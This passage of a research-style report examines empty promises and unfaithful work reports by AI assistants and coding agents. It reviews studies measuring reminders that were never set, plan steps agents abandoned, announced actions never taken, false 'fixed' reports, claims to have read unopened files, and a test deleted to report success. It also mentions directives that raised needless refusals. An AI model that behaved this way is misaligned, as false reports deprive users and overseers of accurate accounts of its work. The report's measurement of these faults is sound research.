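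The 7.6% is a share of promises, not of requests. When a model did set a reminder, it usually reported "Done, reminder set", which is a completion report and so doesn't count as a promise. Only 3% of reminder requests failed, so the risk to someone asking for a reminder was lower.

The checker may also have missed failures by assistants that had tools. In the memory setup, Llama called the memory tool in 62.8% of its replies, about 184 of 293, and the checker counted those replies as successes. But only 50 of the requests were about remembering something, so at least 134 of the successes were replies to other requests, such as reminders. According to the study's list of what each setup can do, memory cannot carry out those requests. Saving "pay rent tomorrow" as a note, for example, doesn't make the assistant run tomorrow to send the reminder. Llama's failure rate of 11.6% in that setup,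 the lowest of the four, is therefore probably too low.

GPT-6.1 Sol avoided failures partly by asking questions. When it had a scheduler, it set something up in 34.8% of its replies, and in most of another 36.5% it asked the user a question before acting. But a user who says "Remind me tomorrow morning" and closes the window before answering will not get a reminder. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for developers describes similar behavior in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear.

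### Three remedies and their cost in needless refusals

Tang and colleagues tried three ways of preventing these failures in the small models.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model about its runtime, using the few factual sentences already described. A stronger version is a set of directives that Tang and colleagues call a capability card. Under these directives, the model must call the right tool immediately if the user wants something done later, never promise an action it hasn't scheduled, and say plainly when no tool can do what the user asks. The third remedy leaves the instructions unchanged and runs the checker on each finished reply. The same model must then rewrite any flagged reply without the impossible promise or false claim.

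The table gives the change from each starting rate in percentage points, for the general helper.

| | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Unanchored promises, scheduler | Needless refusals, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 45.9% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| Stating the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +6.4 | +1.9 |
| Directives | −40.6 | −4.4 | +0.7 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | −5.6 | +0.8 |

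Without tools, the assistant can't do anything the users ask, so no refusal is needless. In that setup, even the plain facts cut failures nearly in half. With a scheduler, the facts did not change the failure rate, and unanchored promises may have increased, though the interval for that change just includes zero. Directives more than doubled needless refusals, as models declined to set reminders they could have set. Rewriting had the best results in this table, but it raised needless refusals by 5 points in the memory setup.

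None of the three approaches got the models to call the tool whenever they made a promise that needed it. The factual sentences describe what happens after the turn but don't tell the model to do anything during it. The directives tell it to call the tool, but a model can also follow them by declining the request without promising anything. Rewriting can't add a tool call because it changes only the text. If the assistant wrote "I'll remind you at 9 am" without creating the reminder, rewriting the reply stops it from misleading the user but doesn't create the reminder.

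Tang and colleagues conclude that the model itself would have to change. They didn't test another option, which is to send the flagged turn back to the model with its tools still available and ask it to make the missing call.

The advantage of rewriting is also somewhat exaggerated. Tang and colleagues argue that the checker's false alarms affect the level of the failure rates but not the differences between remedies, because the same checker scored them all. This is doubtful for rewriting. If the checker wrongly flags an honest reply and then accepts the new version, rewriting appears to have removed a failure that never existed. Rewriting also requires a capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol in the study, to check every reply. A developer who can afford that might do better to have the model write the replies.

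### Why old chat logs contain few empty promises

Tang and colleagues also looked for empty promises in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Those assistants had no tools, so any promise to act later was empty. In a sample of 49,368 replies, the checker flagged 2.7 per 1,000 as containing empty promises. The human check confirmed only 7 of 49, which lowers the estimate to about 0.39 per 1,000, or one in 2,600 replies. With so few confirmed cases, the real figure could easily be half or twice that.

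This is compatible with a failure rate of 45.9% because the two rates have different denominators. Every request in the experiment asked for something to happen later, whereas few WildChat messages did. Suppose that one message in 1,000 asked for later action and that 39% of the replies to those messages contained an empty promise. The rate over all replies would then be

0.001 × 0.39 = 0.00039, or 0.39 per 1,000.

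The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real share. It was evidently small, because when Tang and colleagues searched WildChat and another large chat log for requests to use in their experiment, no candidate passed their review. The calculation also leaves out promises like the one in the TechRadar story, where the user wanted the work done immediately and the assistant put it off. The experiment did not cover those either, so how often assistants volunteer to work between messages is still unknown.

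The WildChat figure is best treated as a measure of past use. OpenAI had newer models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. It cautions that people now use AI differently, and that old public conversations may not show which failures occur in current use or how often. As more people ask assistants to remind them, watch for events and follow up, the overall rate could rise even if models get no worse at answering each request.

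### What OpenAI's guidance says about later work

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a guide to how the company wants its models to behave, says the assistant should be forthright about its capabilities and actions. Saying "Stage 1 is in progress" breaks that rule if nothing is running. An example in the *Model Spec* shows a better way to handle a job too long for a single reply. The assistant converts the first part of a file, explains that its messages have a length limit, and asks the user to write "continue" for the next part. It can keep this implied promise because the user's message will start it running again.

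OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document describes a goal, which models don't always meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with the specification on 72% of OpenAI's test prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The 596 prompts cover the whole document, but only in short text conversations. They do not yet cover agentic settings, where an assistant uses tools, so the scores are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT makes empty promises.

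*GPT-5.2*, a system prompt that users say they extracted from ChatGPT, contains a more direct instruction. It tells the model that it is "incapable of performing work asynchronously or in the background" and forbids it from asking users to wait and from estimating when it will finish. OpenAI has not published the prompt, but if it is genuine, the company was using a remedy much like the directives Tang and colleagues tested.

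Such a blanket statement would no longer be true of ChatGPT as a whole. According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can now run tasks at set times, watch for changes and, on some plans, respond to events such as a new email. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says a browsing task can continue after the user leaves the conversation, but stops if a website requires the user to sign in.

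An assistant may therefore be able to keep a promise to one user but not to another. "I'll remind you at exactly 9 am" requires a paid plan, because free accounts get only loose windows such as "morning". A free account can have at most three active tasks, so a fourth reminder is impossible until one of them ends or the user pauses or deletes one. A task created inside a project can't open the project's files, so an assistant that promises there to summarise an uploaded report every Monday won't be able to read it.

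Users can check whether ChatGPT has set up a task, because it confirms new tasks in the conversation and lists them on a page called Scheduled. If a promised task isn't listed, ChatGPT probably has nothing set up to carry it out. A listed task can still fail to run, because OpenAI pauses tasks that are inactive or need the user's approval. Deleting or archiving a conversation also pauses any task attached to it.

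## How often do coding agents take the steps they announce?

A coding agent is an assistant that works through a programming task by making a series of tool calls. It can usually open files, edit them and run tests, so it is able to do most of what it announces. In the largest count of how often agents carry out their stated steps in real work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings of developers using agents in their own projects. Of these sessions, 2,646 had both a tool-call log and a plan that the researchers' software could extract. In those sessions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had stated.

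Comparing plans with logs misses many broken promises and counts some steps as abandoned when they weren't, so the 27.7% figure is not a reliable measure of how often agents break their promises.

### Comparing a plan with a log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort every planned step and every tool call into one of six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising the work (through task lists and sub-agents), and other. The plan and the log each become a sequence of types. Divergence is the share of the plan that is missing from the log:

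divergence = 1 − LCS / number of planned steps

The longest common subsequence (LCS) here is the largest number of planned steps that appear in the log in the same order, even if other actions come between them. Divergence is 0 if the log contains the whole plan in order and 1 if it contains none of it.

Suppose an agent writes, "I'll read the date parser, fix it, run the tests and update the documentation." The types of action in this plan are, in order, read, write, execute and write. The table shows two ways the session might continue.

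| What the agent does | Types in the log | LCS | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the billing code, edits it, and runs a command that lists the changed files | read, write, execute | 3 | 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 |
| Does all four things, but updates the documentation before running the tests | read, write, write, execute | 3 | 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 |

The first agent did nothing it had announced and the second did everything, yet they get the same score.

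Mean divergence across the 2,646 sessions was 0.357. The median was 0.333, the score for a three-step plan with one step missing. Scores ranged from 0 to 1.

### What the 27.7% means

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define the abandonment rate as the share of planned action types that the agent never executed. By that definition, the agent that edited only the billing code abandoned nothing, because its log contains a read, a write and an executed command. The method misses broken promises because any edit in the session's log can count as the promised edit, even one the agent made before the promise. The typical session had 59 actions and a plan of only six steps, so a promised edit will nearly always have a match.

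Other features of the method also raise the figure. About one in five of the steps the software extracted from prose were never in the text. The software also classifies planned steps by cue words but tool calls by the name of the tool or command, so it might file "run a search for other uses of the parser" under executing and the search itself under reading. The method also doesn't check whether the developer has released the agent from a step, so if the developer says "leave the documentation for now", the step can still count as abandoned.

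Agents are sometimes right to skip a planned step. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported software faults. The usual instructions gave a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix the fault, and test the fix. These plans came from the prompt, so an agent that followed them was obeying instructions rather than keeping a promise, but the runs show what happens when an agent departs from a plan.

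GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs, where the bug report probably contained enough information to find the problem. It followed the plan more closely on hard bugs. In some other cases, models fixed a bug only when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. With the plan, they had written a faulty reproduction test and then repeatedly tried and failed to satisfy it. However, two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, followed the plan significantly more closely in the runs that succeeded. A count of missing steps doesn't show whether departing from the plan was good judgement or a failure.

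Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code when the agent had strayed further from its plan. The odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.35. This is some reassurance about the code that agents wrote, but it is little evidence about promises they forgot, because an agent that never touches the date parser leaves no lines there for the developer to correct. A measure that gives the same score to an agent that did everything and one that did nothing is also unlikely to predict much.

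The share of specific promises that agents broke could therefore be well above or well below 27.7%, and subtracting that figure from 100% does not give the share they kept.

### What a count of specific promises would need

*Waypoint* (2026) studies a tool that lets developers and coding agents work out a plan together before the agent starts. The researchers took specific commitments that developers had introduced while reviewing a plan and traced each one into the accepted plan and then into the work. They counted a commitment as followed if the code, the tests or the agent's recorded actions showed that the agent had implemented it.

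One developer wanted the server to decide the order of a list. The accepted plan explicitly ruled out setting the order in the browser after the page had loaded, but the agent set it there anyway. Comparing only action types would have missed this, because the plan called for an edit and the agent made one. In another case, the last step of the plan was to check the finished work against each requirement. This check appeared in the session log only where the plan was repeated, so a keyword search would have found a match even though the log had no record of the agent doing the check.

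To apply this approach to SWE-chat, researchers would need to take each promise through the six steps from promise to verdict and record whether an agent that skipped an announced action had told the developer. The collection's 14,459 commits (saved versions of the code) would help them judge whether a promised fix worked.

If agents kept about 75% of their promises, a sample of 290 independent promises would be enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. But promises from the same project are not independent. In the SWE-chat data, differences between projects accounted for about 15% of the variation in divergence. A sample should therefore draw on many of the 205 projects and be somewhat larger than 290.

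### Agents that write a plan and then carry it out

A controlled experiment avoids some of these difficulties by having every agent write a plan before it starts. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three open-weight models and 500 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. For each fault, the model wrote a plan and then worked one action at a time with the plan in its prompt, but it was free to depart from the plan.

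A program then used fixed rules to match the planned steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as followed only if it could match every checkable step in the stated order, though the agent could take other actions in between. The table gives the share of plans it counted as followed.

| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | 33.4% | 47.9% | 33.3% |
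| 4–5 | 25.6% | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| 6–7 | 15.5% | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| 8–10 | 21.2% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| All plans | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22% to 45% across coding, web and simulated household tasks, but Gemma's 12.1% on coding falls below that range. DeepSeek's apparent recovery at 8 to 10 steps is probably noise, since that figure varied by about 12 points between repeated runs.

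The scoring could explain most of why these rates look so much worse than an abandonment rate of 27.7%, because a single missed step fails the whole plan. If an agent had a 73% chance of carrying out each step at its place in the plan, it would complete a five-step plan 0.73⁵ = 21% of the time, a seven-step plan 11% of the time and a nine-step plan 6% of the time. Qwen's results for plans of four or more steps are close to these figures. Completion rates would fall with plan length even if agents failed at the same rate on every step, so the decline doesn't show that agents get worse at following a plan as they go on.

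The matching is also unreliable. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 runs on the household tasks. The program agreed only weakly with them (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), but the two people agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35). Loosely worded steps evidently make it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. In the coding runs, some plans may have been marked as failed because the program missed a step the agent had taken. None of the three models is among the strongest available, so the percentages may not apply to the best current agents.

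Writing a plan did little to help the agents fix faults. DeepSeek fixed 38.4% of them without a plan and 36.0% with one, and Gemma stayed at about 12.6%. Only Qwen improved, from 17.9% to 22.3%. All three models fixed more when the scaffold enforced the plan. In that version, the model chose one of four ways to organise the work, such as a fixed list of steps or a set of subgoals, and the scaffold ran the task that way. DeepSeek then fixed 41.5%, Qwen 31.3% and Gemma 25.7%.

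Enforcing the order of a plan does not ensure that the agent finishes it. On the household tasks, agents working through a fixed list under the scaffold's control completed every step before reaching the action limit in only 54% to 73% of tasks. Agents that could rewrite the rest of the plan after each step completed 100% of their plans, but that is a much easier standard, because an agent can complete a revised plan that leaves out something it originally promised.

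A model's habits also affect whether it follows a plan. When Liu and colleagues told agents to fix the fault first and write the reproduction test afterwards, Devstral-small often still wrote the test first. With no plan, the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to editing it, skipping the tests. If habits have the same effect on plans that agents write themselves, a model that doesn't usually run tests would be the most likely to break a promise to run them. Nobody has tested this directly.

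### Announcing an action and then stopping

Sometimes an agent says it is acting and immediately stops. In a bug report on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user describes pasting in an error and telling GPT-4.1 to fix it. The model replied, "I'm applying these fixes now for both controllers", but changed nothing. The user had to send another message, which cost money. In the report, *Sometimes chatgpt 4.1 does not perform the action it says it does*, which concerns a version of Cursor from June 2025, the user calls the fault occasional but gives no rate.

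The cause is how a scaffold decides that a turn is over. If the model's output contains a tool call, the turn continues. If it contains only text, the scaffold usually treats it as the final reply and returns control to the user. A person can say "I'm applying these fixes now" and then start work, but a model has to include the tool call in the same output as that sentence, or its turn ends.

A model can also fail to act because it writes a tool call in the wrong format. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as ordinary text in 349 runs, and the scaffold could not execute them. The scaffold returned errors and eventually stopped the run. If it had accepted any text as a final reply, the user would have received a message announcing an action that the model had not taken.

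Under the definitions used for other promises, an agent breaks a promise if it says "I'm applying these fixes now", has the tools to make the fixes, and ends its turn without making them, because the action was due at once.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project for evaluating agents on many benchmarks, uses the label "Plan Over Implementation" for agents that stop at planning or analysis. To apply it, a reviewer identifies what the agent had to produce, checks that no tool call produced any version of it, and looks for an announced next step or an unfinished analysis in the final messages. The label does not apply if the agent admitted that the work was incomplete, asked for help or hit an explicit time limit. An agent that claims to have finished but produced nothing gets a different label.

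This procedure would miss some broken promises. If the agent in the Cursor report had fixed one controller, announced the second fix and stopped, the label would not apply, because the agent had done part of the work. The definition also mentions agents that ran out of steps partway through a plan. A reviewer should record these cases separately if the scaffold cut the agent off, because the agent did not choose to stop.

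Similar announcements can remain in pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent pull requests with the code and flagged 406 (1.7%) as badly mismatched. They advise reviewers to check that the pull request contains changes and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Such a phrase in a finished pull request suggests that the agent wrote the description before doing the work and never updated it. The 1.7% doesn't measure how often this happens, because it covers several kinds of mismatch and the scoring method found only 55% of the mismatches that people had identified in a test sample.

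### Sending the agent back to work

A scaffold can catch this fault before the user sees it. Agentic, a software package for building agents, includes a check called CommitmentGate, which runs when the model tries to end its turn with no tool call pending. If the reply contains a phrase such as "Let me analyze..." and the model hasn't used any tools, the check holds the reply back, shows the user the announcement as a sign that the agent is thinking, and runs the model again with a reminder to follow through. A companion module searches for phrases such as "I'll check that" and extracts the first one.

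Unlike the rewriting step Tang and colleagues tested on empty promises, this check lets the model try again with its tools still available, so it can make the missing call.

The check applies only when the model hasn't used any tools, so, taken literally, it would miss an agent that read two files, announced an edit and stopped. An agent that is nudged might also open another file instead of making the edit. A stricter check would record the announced action and look for it in the log before letting the turn end. It would also have to let the agent stop when it should, for instance when it needs permission to delete something.

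Developers can also try to prevent the fault through the agent's instructions. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) includes a prompt built around a to-do list. For any task of about three or more steps, the agent must first create the list. It must then keep exactly one item marked as in progress, add new tasks as it discovers them, and mark each one completed "the moment it is actually done". The scaffold shows the model the list before every turn and inserts a reminder if the model hasn't made one at the start.

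These instructions mainly help the model keep track of its steps. They do not stop it from announcing the next item and ending its turn, although a scaffold that holds the list could keep the run going while an item remains open. There is some evidence that repeating the plan helps. When Liu and colleagues repeated the prescribed plan every five steps, all four models fixed more faults, although only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely and the other three followed it about as closely as before.

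### Promises in reply to code review

Code review is a natural place to look for specific promises. A reviewer comments on particular lines of a pull request, the agent may reply "I'll fix this", and later versions of the code show whether it did. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. In 6,519 of them, a person reviewed an agent's code.

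In one conversation that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a reviewer asked the agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent replied that it would revert the changes and create the new pull request. When the reviewer later asked where the pull request was, the agent said that it could not create pull requests directly. After 11 more messages, the reviewer complained that the agent should admit what it can't do before offering to do it. The agent could not keep its promise to create the pull request, although it may have been able to revert the changes. *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of more than 900,000 agent pull requests, notes that some agents can't act on review comments at all.

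Zhong and colleagues report that 17.5% of conversations about agent-written code led to a related code change straight after the reviewer's opening comments, compared with 47.6% for code written by people. These figures count only changes in conversations that ended before an agent replied. About two thirds of conversations about agent-written code continued past that point, compared with almost none of those about human-written code. Among the conversations that ended there, about half led to a change in both groups (17.5% out of 33.6% for agent-written code), so the gap doesn't show that agents ignore reviewers. Neither figure is a follow-through rate, because the agent had not yet promised anything in these conversations.

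To measure how often coding agents keep their promises, researchers would need to select the replies in which an agent promised a change and then check the later code, much as Chen and Gurevych did for conference paper authors. Zhong and colleagues already have a way to check the code. They count a change only if it addresses the comment and remains in the code when the project accepts the pull request. They checked 50 of their language model's judgements on this by hand, and all 50 were right. The rule would need adjusting for promises, because an agent that makes the promised change has kept its promise even if the project rejects the pull request for another reason.

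Counting review threads that the site marks as resolved or outdated can overstate how many problems were fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) tested a rule of this kind, which treats a concern as resolved once the lines under the comment have changed. On artificial project histories, where the researchers knew whether each problem remained, the rule wrongly marked 72.9% of the remaining problems as resolved. It counted cosmetic edits and partial fixes as resolutions, and it missed every case in which a problem came back after a fix.

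Rerunning the tests for the specific problem whenever relevant code changed cut the error to 11–13%. Those histories used small, predictable programs, so the error could be larger in real projects. Stopping at the first successful test detected none of the problems that returned.

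## Does a later report of "fixed" show that the promise was kept?

When an assistant promises to fix the date parser after a refactor, the programmer usually relies on its closing message to find out whether it did. Developers often give a coding agent a long task and come back to a summary. Yang, He and colleagues note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) that this summary becomes the main account of the work for the developer and any agent that takes over later. But the model writes the summary, so "I've fixed the date parser" is another claim to check against the log.

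In one case, a developer reported that a server couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and wrote that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent didn't find the cause until the developer objected. Its routine was throwing away every database command because each one began with a comment.

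Agents can also mislead each other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed an earlier attempt and found a nearly finished task list but no edits. It ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete without changing anything.

### What a final report leaves out

Final reports mention only a small share of the actions taken. In the SWE-chat sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the typical log had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

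That figure is somewhat too low, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. If an agent edits the billing code three times and reports "I refactored the billing code", two of the edits count as omitted. Readers also wouldn't want a report that listed all 59 actions.

The omissions that matter here are promises the agent forgot. Only 5.3% of the claims concerned something the agent had not done, the category that would include an admission that it had skipped the parser. If the report doesn't mention the parser, the user can't tell whether the agent fixed it or forgot it. A lack of detail in the report doesn't show that the agent departed from its plan, either. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone did poorly (average F1 of 0.20), and it did no better when the agent had kept to its plan.

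Another 32% of the claims were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". Users most need to check these, but a list of actions often can't confirm them. Some are still plainly unsupported. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained only file reads, three edits and a command that lists changes.

### Whether reports drift back toward the plan

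An agent that drops part of its plan might still describe the work as if it had carried out the whole plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested for this with what they call a repair index. As in their comparison of plans with logs, they reduced each record to a sequence of action types and found the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two records:

repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

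The index is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log. Suppose an agent plans to read the date parser, fix it, run the tests and update the documentation (read, write, execute, write). It reads and edits the parser, then stops. If it reports "I fixed the parser, ran the tests and updated the documentation" (write, execute, write), the plan contains all three items but the log contains only one, so the index is 3/3 − 1/3 = 0.67. If it reports only that it read and fixed the parser, the index is 2/2 − 2/2 = 0.

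Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was exactly 0, so reports did not generally fit the plan better. But the index tended to rise with divergence, the share of the plan missing from the log. The Spearman correlation between their rankings of the sessions was 0.548, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

Part of that correlation is built into the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, it also contains everything the report shares with the plan, so the index can't be above 0 whatever the agent writes. The more of the plan the agent leaves out, the higher the index can go. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich showed that the lengths of the records don't explain the correlation, but adjusting for length doesn't remove this limit on the index. A better test would substitute reports from other sessions and measure how much of the correlation remains. Agents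 may well write their reports from the plan, but the correlation of 0.548 overstates the evidence that they do.

### Misreporting as a share of complaints

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the study of 20,574 coding sessions, Tang and colleagues classified what had gone wrong in the 16,118 episodes where a developer pushed back. In 22.58% of them, the developer had caught the agent misreporting the status of its work, typically by claiming success too early. The figure is approximate because the language model that assigned the labels matched the experts on 84% of a sample.

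In one episode, a developer asked an agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent reported that all 10 items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer's next message was an error showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't mean that about a fifth of completion reports are false. The study didn't count reports that drew no complaint, which include both true reports and false ones that nobody checked. For example, a developer who never types a day-first date has no reason to complain that the parser still misreads such dates.

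Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per user message fell. Agents may therefore have misreported less often even as the share rose. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 user messages and the share rose from 20% to 30%, misreports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages. The mix of tools also shifted late in the period toward command-line agents, whose episodes involved misreporting more often (26.66%) than those of agents in code editors (20.36%). Within each group, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

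Agents corrected problems unprompted in only 2.99% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution. In 91.49% the agent acted after the developer objected, and in the rest the developer took over. These figures cover every kind of problem, not just misreporting. They also understate self-correction, because the study includes only problems that drew an objection. It would normally leave out cases where an agent corrected its own false report before the developer replied.

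### How many reports contain a false claim

Yang and colleagues estimated how often work reports contain unfaithful claims. They drew sessions at random from SWE-chat and compared 435 work reports with the records of the work. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records established. Allowing for sampling error, the share is between about 33% and 42%. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is less reliable than having two people label them independently. The standard was fairly lenient, since a missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

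This is a rate per report, and a report makes several claims. If a report makes four independent claims and each has an 11% chance of being unfaithful, the chance that at least one is unfaithful is 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37%. So most individual claims could still be sound. But "I've fixed the date parser" may be less reliable than the average claim. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, and 69.3% of them overstated the success of the work.

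A stricter definition gives a much smaller number. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 4,788 sessions from the same collection for agents that oversold their success. She counted a case as severe only if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, and found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions. In 3,627 sessions from her own research group, Transluce, the rate was 0.1%. In one of her examples of overselling, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert and then announced that it had converted the set. For someone relying on a particular promise, the 37% is more relevant, because a false "fixed" can leave the parser broken without being blatant.

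### Claims to have read unopened files

Recorded sessions seldom show exactly what the agent had to do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by giving agents a task with a countable requirement. Each agent had to review a collection of 100 to 519 files, write a short brief and explain how it had scoped the review. The five collections were a billing service, a payments service, a set of server configurations, a software team's backlog and 240 mathematical proofs. All were small enough for every commercial model to read in full.

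The scoring generously counted a file as covered if the agent, or any helper agent it started, saw even one line unique to that file. If the agent missed a file, a language model classified the agent's report as falsely claiming a full review, not mentioning the gap, or admitting it. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini, which refused the three code reviews and had 40.

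| Model | Runs that missed a file | Of those: falsely claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
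| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents. Claude Opus 5, reviewing the proofs, listed how many it had read line by line and called the unread ones the main gap in its report.

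Agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if they claimed full coverage in all 366 complete reviews, only 47% of their claims (366 of 775) would have been true.

The false claims also hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew to look further.

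Smyth and colleagues also told six of the models either to use helper agents or to work alone. Helpers cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the share that falsely claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users were still better off with helpers, because the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

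These rates don't apply to coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They tuned the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have affected that model's results. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of the incomplete runs, but a consistent verdict can still be wrong. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and other newer models.

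Still, the experiment comes closer than the session studies to testing a promise. The agent accepted the task of reviewing a known set of files, and the log shows whether it opened them. A few runs also had the fault described in the Cursor report, in which the agent announces work and then stops. Eight of the 200 DeepSeek and Qwen runs at first delivered no review, and most of these ended with a message that work was still under way. Smyth and colleagues reran all eight, so these failures don't appear in the table.

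They suggest that training may reward the appearance of a finished job. A grader that sees only an agent's summary will score an agent that claims a full review higher than one that admits a gap. Alternatively, agents may nearly always have done the work they reported during training, so they never learned to distinguish doing it from reporting it. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. OpenAI has said that graders that saw only a summary caused its earlier o3 model to make false claims about its actions, and that it trained later models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

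### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

OpenAI has measured how often ChatGPT makes false statements about its work in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a language model grade replies from real conversations, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The table shows how many replies per 100,000 had each fault.

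| Fault | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have completed the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to be working in the background when it isn't | 16.0 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4 therefore made a false claim of completion in about one ChatGPT reply in 390. This rate isn't comparable with the 37% for coding reports, because it counts every reply, including answers to simple questions, whereas each coding report described a piece of work. Williams and colleagues also left out OpenAI's coding agent Codex, business accounts and conversations with attached files, which are where people are most likely to delegate long tasks.

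False statements about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, probably because of the model and not because of what users asked. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had it write new replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's time. The rate in those replies was 198.2, close to the 206.8 they later found in real use. The method isn't always so accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5, and the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21.

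ChatGPT told the TechRadar journalist that work was in progress when nothing was running. The last row is the closest available measure of how often this happens: 8.3 per 100,000 replies, or about one in 12,000. The grader looked for claims that work was already under way, so it might not have counted promises to start later.

### Which reports a user can rely on

An admission of failure is more credible than a claim of success, and users can usually believe it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent has little to gain from inventing a failure.

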